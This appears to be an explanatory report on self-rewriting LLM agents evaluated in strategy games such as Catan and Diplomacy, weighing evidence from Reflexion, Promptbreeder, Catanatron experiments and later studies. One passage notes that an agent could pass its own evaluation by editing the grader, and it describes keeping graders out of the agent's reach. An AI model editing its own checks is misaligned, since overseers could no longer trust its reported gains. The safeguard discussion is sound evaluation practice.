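# LLM agents that improve themselves by rewriting their prompts and code: evidence from strategy games

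## What a self-rewriting agent is, and why games are used to test it

A self-rewriting agent is software that uses a large language model to attempt a task, examines how the attempt went, and changes its own instructions or code before trying again. The language model itself stays the same. Researchers have built such agents since 2023 for programming, mathematics, web search and games, and they usually call the process self-improvement or self-evolution. It is hard to tell whether an agent has improved, because a later version that wins more games may have a better strategy, but it may also have had luckier dice rolls or be the luckiest of many versions the agent tried.

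### The parts of an agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed unless the model is trained again. The model cannot see a game board, run a program or retain anything from earlier games by itself, so other software has to turn the board into text, pass it to the model, make the move the model chooses and return the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and keeps track of the task. The harness is also called a scaffold, the model inside it is the base model, and the two together make an agent. A prompt is the text the base model receives at a given moment, including its standing instructions, the current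 situation and whatever the scaffold has saved from earlier.

The scaffold makes a large difference. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evaluations in which the same base model ran inside several production scaffolds. The way the model failed, such as stopping before it had tested its work or repeating a command that did not work, varied more with the scaffold's design than with the model's family. The amount of text the model processed per solved task could differ tenfold. There is therefore room to improve an agent without changing its weights, and since base models can write both prose and code, the next question is whether they can make those improvements themselves.

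The player is the part of the system that chooses moves in a game, and it can be either a prompted player or an ordinary program. A prompted player calls the base model for every decision. *Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) includes an example prompt for the board game Catan. It contains a description of the board, buildings and roads, a numbered list of legal actions, and instructions to reason step by step and put one number in a box. The model may also write down a longer plan. If the player is an ordinary program, a language model may have written it, but the program doesn't call one during the game.

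### One evolution cycle

In this report, self-evolution means that language models repeatedly change an agent's notes, prompt or code based on results, without human edits. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) represents a single step as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the current agent, τ is the record of what it saw and did, r is the feedback (a score or a written comment), and Π′ is the changed agent. An evolution cycle is one pass of playing, analysing, rewriting and testing again.

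In an invented example, a prompted player loses five games of Catan to the same bot, scoring 4, 3, 5, 4 and 3 points when a win takes ten. The scaffold sends the game records to the base model and requests an explanation. The model's explanation is that the player built its first city around turn 60, long after its opponent, and so drew too few resource cards in the second half of the game. Another call to the model rewrites the player's prompt, replacing the advice to build whatever the player's cards allow with an instruction to save ore and grain for a city first. If the player were a program, the edit would go into its code, perhaps as a higher value for cities in the formula that ranks moves. The new version plays five fresh games, scores 6, 4, 7, 3 and 5, and replaces the old one because the average has risen from 3.8 to 5.0 points.

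The rise of 1.2 points may be progress, but it could easily be chance, because five games are very few when dice decide so much. The explanation may also be false. Perhaps the opponent built cities sooner because its opening settlements stood next to ore and grain and the player's did not. In that case, the player's late cities were a symptom of poor placement, and an instruction to save for a city does little for a player with no ore coming in. Shah and Kathrotia describe the same difficulty in software tasks. A single failed run mixes random slips with lasting faults in the scaffold, and a model that reflects only on that run cannot tell them apart. It tends to add a narrow rule after each failure, until the instructions are long and contradict one another. Their remedy is to compare many runs, especially successful and failed runs of the same task.

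Whether a new version is kept depends on the evaluator, meaning the opponents, the number of games and the scoring rule. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the weights and the evaluator fixed while it edits the scaffold, and Shah and Kathrotia want the grading scripts and logs in storage that the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, an agent could pass its own test by editing it, without getting any better. The comparison also needs a static baseline, an unchanging player that faces the same opponents.

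### Four things an agent can rewrite

The smallest change an agent can make to itself is to add a note. After a game, it saves a remark such as "this opponent puts the robber on our ore", and the scaffold adds the remark to the next prompt without changing the standing instructions.

The agent can also rewrite those instructions. A new prompt applies to every later game, and it can change the order of priorities, how the scaffold describes the board, or the reasoning steps the model should follow. In practice, notes and prompts are hard to separate, because a note that the scaffold always inserts works much like another instruction.

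When the player is a program, the agent can rewrite the program's code, for example by changing a number in a formula or adding a routine that looks several moves ahead. A program carries out a rule every time, whereas a prompted model may overlook it. However, a faulty edit can stop the program from running at all.

Finally, an agent can rewrite the process that does the rewriting. In the Catan example, this could mean that the analysis compares ten wins with ten losses instead of reading the records of five losses alone, or that a new version must play fifty games instead of five before it replaces its predecessor. Shah and Kathrotia see a trade-off between editing only the playing scaffold, which keeps the search predictable, and editing the optimiser itself, which can produce better search tools but takes more computation.

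All four differ from training, which adjusts the model's weights through many small numerical steps, requires access to those weights, and can alter the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. A rewritten prompt or program is a file, so people can read it, compare it with the previous version and restore that version. Rewriting also works with models that companies offer only through a paid interface. However, a rewritten scaffold can only bring out what the base model is already able to do, or store what it has worked out. It can't add new abilities the way training can. Shah and Kathrotia's diagnosis stage therefore includes a rule that the optimiser should leave the scaffold alone if the model's tools worked, the information reached the model intact, and every retry still failed on the substance of the problem.

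The survey by Gao and colleagues uses a broader definition of self-evolution that also includes changes to the model's weights. Two of its conditions are still useful for the narrower definition. The change must come from the agent's own experience, and its effect must last. A model that corrects a mistake partway through an answer but doesn't retain the correction afterwards therefore doesn't count as self-evolving.

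### Three systems from 2023

The idea took shape in three papers of 2023, each about a different part of the agent.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (March 2023) had a model criticise its own failed attempts in writing. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection step turns the score and the record into a short lesson, which is stored in memory for the next try. The memory usually held only one to three lessons. On AlfWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in text form, an agent with GPT-3 as its base model completed 130 tasks within 12 rounds, while a version that retried without reflection stopped improving after six or seven. In a test on questions about Wikipedia articles, written reflection added 8 percentage points over keeping only the record of the last attempt, which suggests that the analysis itself contributed to the gain. But the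 agent was retrying the same task each time, so a lesson about which drawer holds the spatula could stay useful. A board game with a new layout and new dice rolls offers fewer such lessons. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's ability to judge itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) stored programs instead of the written remarks used in *Reflexion*. GPT-4 wrote short pieces of code to carry out tasks in Minecraft, such as crafting a shovel. The scaffold ran the code, returned any error messages and prompted GPT-4 to revise it. A separate GPT-4 call checked whether the task was done. Code that passed was saved in a library, and the agent could later retrieve it and combine it into more complex skills. The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods.

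The full agent was tested in a new world on four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded every time and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without its library of stored skills, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds. The library saved time, but most of the ability to solve the tasks came from GPT-4 and the other parts of the scaffold.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, September 2023) treats prompts as a breeding population. The system picks two prompts, tries each on a random batch of 100 training questions, and overwrites the worse one with an altered copy of the better. The base model writes the altered copy from the old prompt P and a "mutation-prompt" M, which tells it how to vary P (P′ = LLM(M + P)). The system also varies M, using a further instruction H (M′ = LLM(H + M)). This is an early case of an agent that rewrites its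 own rewriting process. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, it scored 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model, against 80.2% for a rival method that varied its prompts with one fixed instruction.

The winning GSM8K prompt in *Promptbreeder* was little more than the word "SOLUTION". An analysis of wrong answers would probably not have suggested it. *Promptbreeder* found it by selecting prompts by score, which didn't require explaining why it worked. *Reflexion* instead improves an agent by having it work out why it failed. Most later systems combine the two approaches, which makes it difficult to tell which one is responsible for their gains.

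### Why games suit the question

A game ends with a result that nobody has to interpret. Catan, for example, ends when a player has ten points. But in many office or household tasks, the agent must first find out whether it has succeeded, and Shinn and colleagues had to use hand-written rules or another model call to check.

Programs can also play many games quickly. The simulator Catanatron plays a game in about 76 milliseconds, according to its project page, *Fast Settlers of Catan Python Implementation*, so a thousand games take little more than a minute. Prompted players lose most of this advantage because a game typically lasts 40 to 100 turns and every decision needs a model call. This is one reason tests of prompted players often use only five or ten games.

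Games also let researchers control the opponents. They can choose weak or strong ones, keep some back for a final test, and include players that use no language model as fixed points of reference. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a careful recent example, covers ten modern board games and includes three such reference players: one that moves at random, one that follows hand-written scores, and one that searches with up to 1,024 simulations per decision. All three faced the same language-model opponents, with the same random seeds and seats. Even so, the results for single games are imprecise. In the arena's main comparison, a model with 12 appearances in Splendor scored 66.7%, with a 95% interval from 40.0% to 90.9%.

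Games lack many of the difficulties of real tasks. The rules are complete and fixed, the goal is given, and the agent can lose repeatedly without harm. A bot also always plays the same way, so an agent may learn to exploit that one bot and little else. Belle and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, which used one game and mainly one fixed opponent. Negative results probably carry over to other settings better than positive ones, because an agent that cannot learn from defeat when feedback is this clear is unlikely to learn when it is less clear.

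### Catan, Catanatron and AlphaBeta

Catan is a board game of building and trading on an island of 19 hexagonal tiles. Every tile except the desert has a number and produces one of five resources (wood, brick, wool, grain and ore). Each turn begins with a roll of two dice. A settlement beside a tile with that total earns its owner one card of the tile's resource, and a city earns two. If the total is seven, nobody collects, players with more than seven cards discard half, and the player whose turn it is moves the robber, a piece that stops one tile from producing. That player may then steal a card from someone who has built beside that tile.

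Players spend resource cards to build. A settlement takes one wood, one brick, one wool and one grain. A city takes three ore and two grain and, as CATAN's *Basic Rules* specify, replaces an existing settlement. Players can also buy development cards, most of which are knights that move the robber. The first player to reach ten victory points wins.

| Source of points | Victory points |
|---|---|
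| Settlement | 1 |
| City | 2 |
| Longest road (at least five segments) | 2 |
| Largest army (at least three knights played) | 2 |
| Certain development cards | 1 each |

Every player starts by placing two settlements, so a player that builds nothing afterwards still finishes with two points. Weak players commonly average between two and four points, which is very little progress beyond the opening. The standard game is for three or four people, who trade and negotiate with one another. Belle and colleagues ran two-player games and left negotiation to future work.

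Catanatron is an open-source Python version of Catan, which its developers maintain to find the strongest possible bot for the game. A player in Catanatron is a short program whose essential function receives the state of the game and the list of legal actions, and returns one of those actions. The Catanatron documentation describes a random seed that lets researchers replay the same starting conditions, a turn limit after which a game ends without a winner, and a log of every action, which they can use to analyze defeats. The simulator gives a program the complete game state, whereas the sample prompt that Belle and colleagues print hides the opponent's resource cards from the model. A prompted player and a program may therefore have different information, which would complicate comparisons between them.

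AlphaBeta is the strongest of the bots that come with Catanatron. It is named after alpha-beta search, a classical method that looks ahead through possible moves, assuming each side picks what is best for itself, and skips branches that cannot change the decision. Catanatron's source code, in *minimax.py*, handles dice by averaging over the possible outcomes. An action a that can lead to several outcomes o has the value V(a) = Σ p(o) × V(o), the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Where the search stops, a scoring function rates the position using features with hand-chosen weights.

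By default the search stops after two moves or 20 seconds. A move is a single action, not a whole turn, so building a road and then a settlement uses up both. AlphaBeta therefore often decides without considering the opponent's reply. It is a competent bot, but its ranking is based on little evidence. It won 80% of only 25 games against the next-best bot, ValueFunction, which is compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 90%. The ranking also compares bots only with other bots, so it doesn't show how AlphaBeta would do against good human players.

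The Catanatron developers invite volunteers to improve AlphaBeta by changing the weights in its scoring function and playing the new version against the old one for 100 games. A self-rewriting agent has to carry out this kind of evolution cycle without a person.

### Three views of self-evolution

Researchers who have tried this disagree about what makes an agent better, and some doubt that the usual explanation is right at all.

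One view is that agents can improve themselves through written analysis and advice. The record of a lost game contains far more information than the final score, and a base model that knows something about strategy can use that record to write guidance for the next game. *Reflexion* uses this idea, and Belle and colleagues applied it to Catan, with separate model roles for analysis, research and rewriting. They report gains over static baselines, and the strongest base model gained the most. If this view is correct, the method should work better as base models improve, because better models should give better advice.

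Others think the agent should write code that plays the game, because a language model is more useful designing a player than playing. A model given written advice may overlook or misapply it at turn 50, while a program applies the same rule at every turn and can search through thousands of positions. Programs also need little enough compute to test over hundreds of games, so the evaluator can tell real gains from luck.

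The sceptical view is that models often get the cause of their defeats wrong, even when their explanations sound plausible, as the one about late cities did, and that any rise in scores comes from repeatedly trying changes and keeping the best. The other two views both assume that the diagnosis is at least roughly right. If the sceptical view is correct, an agent that has no access to its game records, makes uninformed changes and keeps whatever scores best would do about as well over the same number of games.

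## The view that a team of LLM roles can improve its own player: the first Catan experiments

Belle and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported the first Catan experiments with self-evolution in the original version of their paper, released in June 2025. Language models were known to struggle to form a plan and stick to it over a hundred turns, even though they can pick a sensible move from a list. The researchers asked whether a team of model calls, each with its own job, could find out why a player was losing and fix the player without human help.

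One argument for using a team is that analyzing losses and writing code are very different jobs. Finding out why a player lost requires reading long game records for patterns, while writing a program requires attention to exact function names and data types. A model that does both in one call may analyze the losses too briefly before writing code. Separate calls also let the scaffold provide only the files and tools each job needs.

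### Four designs, from a fixed prompt to a team

BaseAgent, the simplest of the four agents, plays from a plain prompt. StructuredAgent has a more carefully formatted prompt that lays out the tiles on a grid, explains the notation and shows what each building produces. Neither agent changes from game to game, so they are the static baselines.

PromptEvolver has two roles. The Player chooses moves, as before. After each batch of games, the Evolver reviews the results, summarises the weaknesses it finds and writes a new prompt for the Player, sometimes with examples of the desired behaviour.

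AgentEvolver has a larger team, which writes the Player as a Python program. Suppose a version of the program has just lost ten games, scoring about three points in each. The Analyzer reads the results and might report that the program kept collecting wool and grain that it never spent. The Strategizer might then propose buying a development card whenever the program has the resources for one. The Researcher finds out what the others need to know, such as how the simulator represents that purchase, and the Coder adds the rule to the program. The Evolver coordinates the team from one cycle to the next. All the roles use the same base model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and the material they receive.

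### Models, games and opponent

Belle and colleagues ran each design with three base models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Mistral AI's Mistral Large. These were leading commercial models in early 2025 but are far behind those of late 2026.

PromptEvolver ran for ten evolution cycles of five games each on a small map. Its best prompt was then tested in ten new games on the full map. AgentEvolver started from a blank file and ran for ten cycles of ten games each. The opponent was always AlphaBeta.

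The fresh games are a sensible precaution, because a prompt that did best over five games may have done so because of lucky dice. The larger map also adds a modest test of whether the advice carries over to a new board. But the opponent was still AlphaBeta, so the final test cannot show whether an agent had learned more than how to play against it.

### What the rewritten prompts gained

AlphaBeta won nearly every game. BaseAgent and StructuredAgent never beat it with any model. PromptEvolver won one game in ten with GPT-4o, one in ten with Claude 3.7 and none with Mistral Large. Because there were so few wins, the argument for improvement depends on mean victory points.

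| Agent | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseAgent | 3.60 | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| StructuredAgent | 3.80 | 4.10 | 2.50 |
| PromptEvolver | 4.40 | 7.20 | 3.70 |
| AgentEvolver, main results | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| AgentEvolver, appendix | 4.50 | 6.10 | 4.00 |

A player that moves at random averages 2.34 points. The two rows for AgentEvolver have a separate problem, and the prompt results are easier to interpret.

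With Claude 3.7, PromptEvolver nearly doubled BaseAgent's score, from 3.70 to 7.20. Its gain over BaseAgent was 22% with GPT-4o and about 3% with Mistral Large. Mistral's gain over StructuredAgent was 48%, but only because Mistral played worse with the formatted prompt than with the plain one. A self-evolving agent should have to beat the better of the two hand-written prompts for its model. By that standard, PromptEvolver gained 3.1 points with Claude 3.7, 0.6 with GPT-4o and 0.1 with Mistral Large.

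Belle and colleagues also list how often each agent held each source of points, which shows where Claude's extra points came from.

| Source of points, Claude 3.7 | BaseAgent | PromptEvolver |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Cities | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Longest road | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Largest army | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Development cards worth a point | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 3.7 | 7.2 |

Development cards accounted for 2.5 of the 3.5 extra points, through the largest army bonus and cards worth a point each. The rest came mostly from upgrading settlements to cities. The evolved player hardly expanded, ending an average game with buildings on 2.2 sites, compared with two at the start and 2.4 for BaseAgent. It upgraded the sites it had and bought cards, a recognisable Catan strategy that depends on ore, grain and wool.

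The number of settlements fell as cities and armies rose, which suggests that the new prompt changed how the model played. This is better evidence than the total, because lucky dice would tend to raise a player's income without changing its style. The strategy's limits may also explain why an average of 7.2 points produced just one win. Two cities and the largest army make six points, and the other four needed to win have to come from the longest road or from a deck with only five one-point cards.

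GPT-4o's gain is less convincing. Of its 0.8 extra points over BaseAgent, 0.6 came from the largest army, which it held in three of its ten games and BaseAgent never held. If a few knight cards had been drawn in different games, most of the improvement could have disappeared.

Belle and colleagues treat long games as a further sign of strength, since a weak opponent should lose quickly. Games against Claude's evolved prompt lasted 135.5 turns on average, compared with 80.8 for BaseAgent. However, AgentEvolver with Mistral Large had the longest games in the paper, at 137.1 turns, but scored only 4.00 points according to the same appendix. A long game may mean that the agent held AlphaBeta back or that AlphaBeta rolled poorly.

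### Why the base model made such a difference

Before any rewriting, the three models performed about equally, with BaseAgent scores between 3.60 and 3.70. Their scores diverged only once they began writing their own prompts.

Claude 3.7 wrote the longest prompts, averaging 754 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They included short-term and long-term plans, with instructions on where to settle, which resources to collect first, when to use development cards and how to respond to the opponent. GPT-4o made smaller additions about the middle of the game, the placement of the robber and trades, which could only be with the bank and ports because these two-player games had no negotiation. Its prompts averaged 440 tokens. Mistral Large mostly reacted to the last result, and its prompts, at 337 tokens, changed little.

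The amount of rewriting cannot explain the gains. By the paper's token-count measure, GPT-4o changed its prompts by 53.4% and Claude 3.7 by 52.7%, yet GPT-4o gained less than a quarter as many points. Mistral Large changed its prompts by 13.9%. The content of the rewrites, or how well the models could use it, must have mattered more.

Belle and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the strategic reasoning of the base model, and that a weaker model becomes a bottleneck. They also say that the models learned what kind of input suited their own decisions. Both claims are plausible, but the same model wrote the prompt and played from it, so the results don't show whether Claude 3.7 wrote better advice or was better at following a long list of instructions. The paper doesn't report swapping prompts between models, which would help to separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o scored seven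 points with Claude's prompt, that would suggest that it could carry out a good plan but had failed to write one.

Some evidence from other games suggests that following advice is part of the difficulty. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, added reflection and planning steps to agents and ranked the results across games, with lower ranks being better. GPT-4o improved from an average rank of 3.4 with neither step to 2.2 with both. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did best with reflection alone, at 5.6, and worsened to 6.1 when planning was added. *Orak*'s explanation is that the extra steps make the prompt too complex for a small model. Mistral Large is not a small model, so the comparison is loose, but the results do show that a scaffold that helps one model can hinder another.

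Another obstacle is the randomness of Catan, which no choice of model removes. Belle and colleagues found that it made the Player's reaction to a new prompt hard for the Evolver to see. With five games per cycle, an Evolver could easily discard good advice after unlucky dice rolls.

### Two sets of results for the code-writing team

AgentEvolver is the design with the full team, so it is the best place to look for a team's benefits. Its results are hard to use because the paper contains two incompatible sets.

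In the main results, AgentEvolver averages 2.73 points with GPT-4o, 2.80 with Claude 3.7 and 2.67 with Mistral Large, which is 14 to 20% more than the random player's 2.34. Belle and colleagues report improvements of 36%, 40% and 34%. Those figures are correct only if the baseline is 2.00 points (2.80 / 2.00 = 1.40), and the paper doesn't label any baseline of 2.00. A player that never builds after the opening scores 2 points, so the comparison may be with the blank file that AgentEvolver started from.

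The appendix lists scores of 4.50, 6.10 and 4.00 points for the same agents. A misprint is unlikely, because for Claude 3.7 and Mistral Large the points from settlements, cities, roads, armies and cards add up exactly to the appendix totals. The appendix games were also much longer, at 120 to 137 turns instead of about 70, so the two sets of scores must come from different games.

The figures may differ because the main results average many versions of the program, including the failures, while the appendix describes ten games by the best version. Catan scores are whole numbers, so the average of ten games has at most one decimal place, as all the appendix scores do. Averages of 2.73 and 2.67 in the main results therefore cannot come from ten games. This explanation is a guess, and Belle and colleagues do not reconcile the figures.

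Whether the team worked depends on which set of figures is right. In the appendix figures, AgentEvolver beats both static baselines with all three models. In the main figures, it loses to both with every model, except for Mistral's StructuredAgent, which played poorly. According to the conclusion, evolving agents "consistently outperform static baselines", but according to the discussion, AgentEvolver "struggled to surpass simpler LLM agents and the AlphaBeta". If the appendix does show only the best versions, both statements could be partly right, with a typical version playing badly and an occasional one playing well. It would then be unclear how much of the gain comes from picking the best version, which any method that produces many varied programs can do.

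The amount of editing supports the same conclusion. Belle and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 changed 53.5% of its program's tokens over the iterations, GPT-4o 27.4% and Mistral Large 5.6%. Yet the gains in their main results are similar, at 40.0%, 36.5% and 33.5% respectively. If the baseline was a blank file, most of the gain could have come from having any working program, rather than from later revisions.

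The description of the models' behaviour also conflicts with the error rates. Belle and colleagues praise GPT-4o for debugging and reliable refinements and fault Mistral Large for unstable code, but only 35% of GPT-4o's iterations were free of errors, compared with 50% for both Mistral Large and Claude 3.7. (A single run of ten cycles cannot produce 35%, so the count must cover more than one run or use some other unit.) Either way, errors were very common, and the team learns nothing about Catan from a cycle spent fixing a crash.

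### Learning an undocumented interface

Belle and colleagues base their case for AgentEvolver less on its score than on what they present as a demonstration that a language model can direct the building of a working player from nothing. The team of LLM roles started with an empty file and no documentation for the Catanatron simulator. It explored, ran code and read the errors to discover how the simulator represents a board, which functions return the legal moves, and what a player must return to make one. By the end it had programs that played complete games and scored better than random play.

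Learning the game's interface is a real achievement, and one that a prompt-writing agent cannot show. But an error message about a missing function is far easier to learn from than a lost game. The message identifies exactly what failed and appears every time the program makes the same mistake. It is also clear whether a fix works, because dice don't affect the result. Interface learning is therefore a good use of an evolution cycle, but it is poor evidence that the same team can diagnose strategy.

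It is also unclear how much the team had to discover. Catanatron is open-source and older than all three models, so some of its code may have been in their training data. The experiment also mixed two tasks. Each cycle could go into making the program run or into making it play better, so a low score could come from failure at either. HexMachina, the October 2025 successor, handles the two tasks in separate phases. Belle and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to AgentEvolver's lack of a lasting memory in which to build up a strategy from cycle to cycle.

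### What separate roles add

These experiments don't show how much the team of roles contributes, because PromptEvolver and AgentEvolver differ in what they rewrite, what they start from and how many games they play, as well as in the number of roles. Measuring the Analyzer's contribution would require removing it, sending the game records straight to the Coder and running the same number of cycles. Belle and colleagues did not run this test, or similar ones for the Researcher and the Strategizer.

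The closest thing to such a test in a game came three months later. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had language models write programs for Wrestle, a contest to push the opponent's ball out of a ring. It compared giving the code-writing model raw data from earlier matches with giving it a report on that data. A separate model call wrote the report, which summarised the data, named the causes of success and failure, and suggested changes. The version with the report won clearly more matches.

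Lv and colleagues attribute this to the form of the data. Match records are long lists of forces, angles and distances, and a model that reads them directly tends to miss what matters or invent things. In their explanation, the analysis step helps by condensing the records. However, each win rate comes from only about ten matches, and the two-step version used extra model calls that the one-step version could have spent on further attempts.

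An example in Lv and colleagues' paper also raises doubts about the quality of the analysis. After matches against an opponent that moved at random, the model criticised the program for being unable to handle several enemies and for being open to encirclement, although a player in Wrestle faces only one enemy. The win rate still rose from 0.47 to 0.55 in the next version, so progress can follow an analysis that is partly nonsense.

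A more careful test, outside games, appeared in May 2026. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of LLM roles, built at Scale AI, that reads another agent's records and reports why it fails. Scouts look at a sample of the records and propose explanations. Investigators test each explanation against every record, and an Orchestrator directs them and writes the report. A coding agent then uses the report to edit the failing agent's scaffold. All the main roles ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

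Manglik and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time while holding the analysis budget at $50 per round. In a separate test without that cap, they had a language model compare the reports in pairs to judge their quality. The Orchestrator working alone won 29.9% of its comparisons. Adding helpers without defined roles raised this to 65.6%, and dividing the helpers into Scouts and Investigators raised it to 76.0%.

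The effect on the repaired agent was much smaller. On 144 unseen tasks involving long professional work with documents, the agent solved 34 after repairs based on the full team's reports, 31 when the helpers had no defined roles, and 32 when the Orchestrator worked alone. The unrepaired agent solved 30.8 on average, and Manglik and colleagues say all of these differences are within the noise of a single trial. A coding agent that saw no records or report reached 35 in its best round. Removing the tool that extracts information from each record had a larger effect, lowering the score to 19.

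On an easier set of spreadsheet tasks, the full team scored 0.879, against 0.828 to 0.838 with any one part missing. But in another trial the same full team scored only 0.80, so chance variation between trials affected the score more than removing any one part did.

Other results favour the team more strongly. When Manglik and colleagues removed the budget cap and spent about $174 per round on analysis, the repaired agent solved 42 of the 144 tasks, the most of any method. Professional engineers who worked from the team's report raised a spreadsheet agent's score from 27.0% to 57.4%, while engineers with a rival system's report reached 43.2%. The engineers' results support better tools more than roles, because the rival system also divided its helpers into Scouts and Investigators but lacked the shared store of processed records and the software for computing over it.

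This fits the results of *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (February 2026), which changed only the role and kept the model (GPT-4o-mini), the data and the task the same. None of the professional titles tested improved the model's performance over having no role. Letting the model write its own plan made its behaviour steadier but no more accurate. A role helped only when it came with a capability that restricted how the model could do the work. AgentEvolver's Coder meets that standard because it has to produce a file that runs. The Strategizer adds only text, and another line in the Coder's prompt might work as well.

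There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from roles themselves. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes each role as a base model b with instructions p and tools τ. If every role has the same b, as in AgentEvolver, one model can switch between the instructions and tools in the same order and reproduce the whole workflow, with the same probability for every possible transcript. It also needs no more compute. Separate roles must each reread the shared history, so their compute grows with Σ(Lₜ + gₜ), where Lₜ is the length of the text the role reads at step t and gₜ the length of the text it writes. A single model that keeps its intermediate results in memory processes only the new text, of length ΔLₜ, so its compute grows with Σ(ΔLₜ + gₜ).

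The team's instructions may still be useful, but the argument implies that a single model can follow them one after another, and that "team" describes how the calls are organised rather than an additional ability. Teams of different models could still have an advantage, but AgentEvolver was not such a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did better on questions that require several linked steps when both sides could spend the same number of tokens on thinking. One of the multi-agent systems it tested gave each worker a role and used another call to merge the answers. These questions have little in common with a hundred turns of Catan and involve no self-evolution, so the result is better evidence about the drawbacks of dividing work than about agents that improve themselves.

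The harshest verdict comes from Smith (2026), who had expected the opposite. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith built an agent that followed the scientific method to write programs for finding recurring patterns in DNA. For each new version, the agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write and run the code, and compare the result with the prediction. When progress stalled, another agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem. The system wrote a program that ran eleven times as fast as a standard tool and had a higher average accuracy score (0.842 against 0.803).

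Smith then followed a preregistered plan to test ten versions of the agent and find which steps had produced the success. The baseline was to request many separate programs from the same model with the same prompt, give no feedback, and keep the best. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat this baseline. The complete system scored below it while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The highest score came from a loop in which the model received only the problem, the interface and its last attempt.

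Smith's experiments cover only one problem, finding patterns in DNA, and it favours blind sampling, in which the model gets no feedback. The literature on programs for this problem goes back three decades, so a model can produce a good one from what it learned in training. Smith also gave the model the interface at the start. AgentEvolver had to find out by trial and error what its program could call, which a model cannot do without seeing error messages. The loop that won in Smith's test kept that kind of feedback by passing the last attempt back to the model, but left out the prescribed hypotheses, the predictions and the second agent.

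## The view that lessons written in words are enough

With Claude 3.7, PromptEvolver nearly doubled its score in Catan, although only the model's prompt changed between versions. Other researchers have taken this idea further by keeping the base model as the player and trying to improve the strategies, memories and advice in its prompt.

The main argument for writing lessons in words is that a language model can apply general advice to situations the advice doesn't mention. Given the rule "don't attack while a stronger neighbour is free to attack you", the model can work out which players are neighbours and which are stronger. A program needs code for each of those judgements. Some games also involve conversation, which a program can hardly manage without a language model.

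*From Player to Master*, a 2026 paper, found that the right text in memory greatly improved a player's results in hold'em poker. The player scored −1.36 with no text, −0.48 with an accurate description of its opponent's strategy, and 1.08 with a person's advice on how to beat that strategy. It could evidently follow good advice, but it was much worse at working out that advice from the description.

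Models have similar trouble when they write the advice themselves. The poker player scored only −0.23 with notes that a model wrote from the results of earlier games. After the note-writing model was trained with reinforcement learning, its notes raised the player's score to 2.03, well above the score with human advice. That training changes weights, so it isn't self-evolution in the sense used here, but the result suggests that writing lessons is harder than following them.

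### Remembering similar positions

An agent can store what happened in particular positions instead of writing general lessons. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Players negotiate, make promises they are free to break, and then move their armies and fleets. A player who holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins.

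At the start of a turn, Richelieu's base model judges which countries are friends or enemies and what each one wants. It then proposes a sub-goal, such as an attack on Germany. The scaffold searches the memory for earlier turns with a similar position and sub-goal. Each stored turn has a rating of how well its sub-goal worked out, based on later events. If similar attacks have low ratings, the model revises the plan. It then negotiates with the other players, comparing what they say with their likely intentions and their record of honesty, and chooses its moves.

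Guan and colleagues filled the memory by having copies of the agent play all seven countries against one another. This method, called self-play, requires no records of human games. Any improvement comes from having more and better examples to retrieve.

Richelieu's main opponent was Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta had trained on human games. When Richelieu played four countries and Cicero three, each Richelieu country won 6.83% of games on average and each Cicero country 6.03%. When Richelieu played three and Cicero four, the figures were 6.70% and 6.10%. More than half of the games had no outright winner. Guan and colleagues typically ran 1,000 games per test, so leads of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. Richelieu did far better against an agent built on AutoGPT, a general-purpose LLM agent, winning 9.10% to 1.63%.

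Guan and colleagues also started from GPT-4 alone and added Richelieu's parts one at a time, with three Richelieu countries facing four Cicero countries.

| Version of the agent | Wins | Eliminated or beaten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding judgements about other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Adding sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding the negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adding reflection with memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
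| Adding self-play games | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Self-play added 1.5 points to the win rate. If each row is based on 1,000 games, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so this is better evidence of learning than the narrow lead over Cicero. But sub-goals, which are a fixed part of the scaffold, added 2.6 points. (The order in which the parts were added may affect how much each seems to contribute.)

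The gains from self-play eventually levelled off. Guan and colleagues explain that later games add fewer new experiences, and that a large memory may return several almost identical examples, which give the model little more information than one would.

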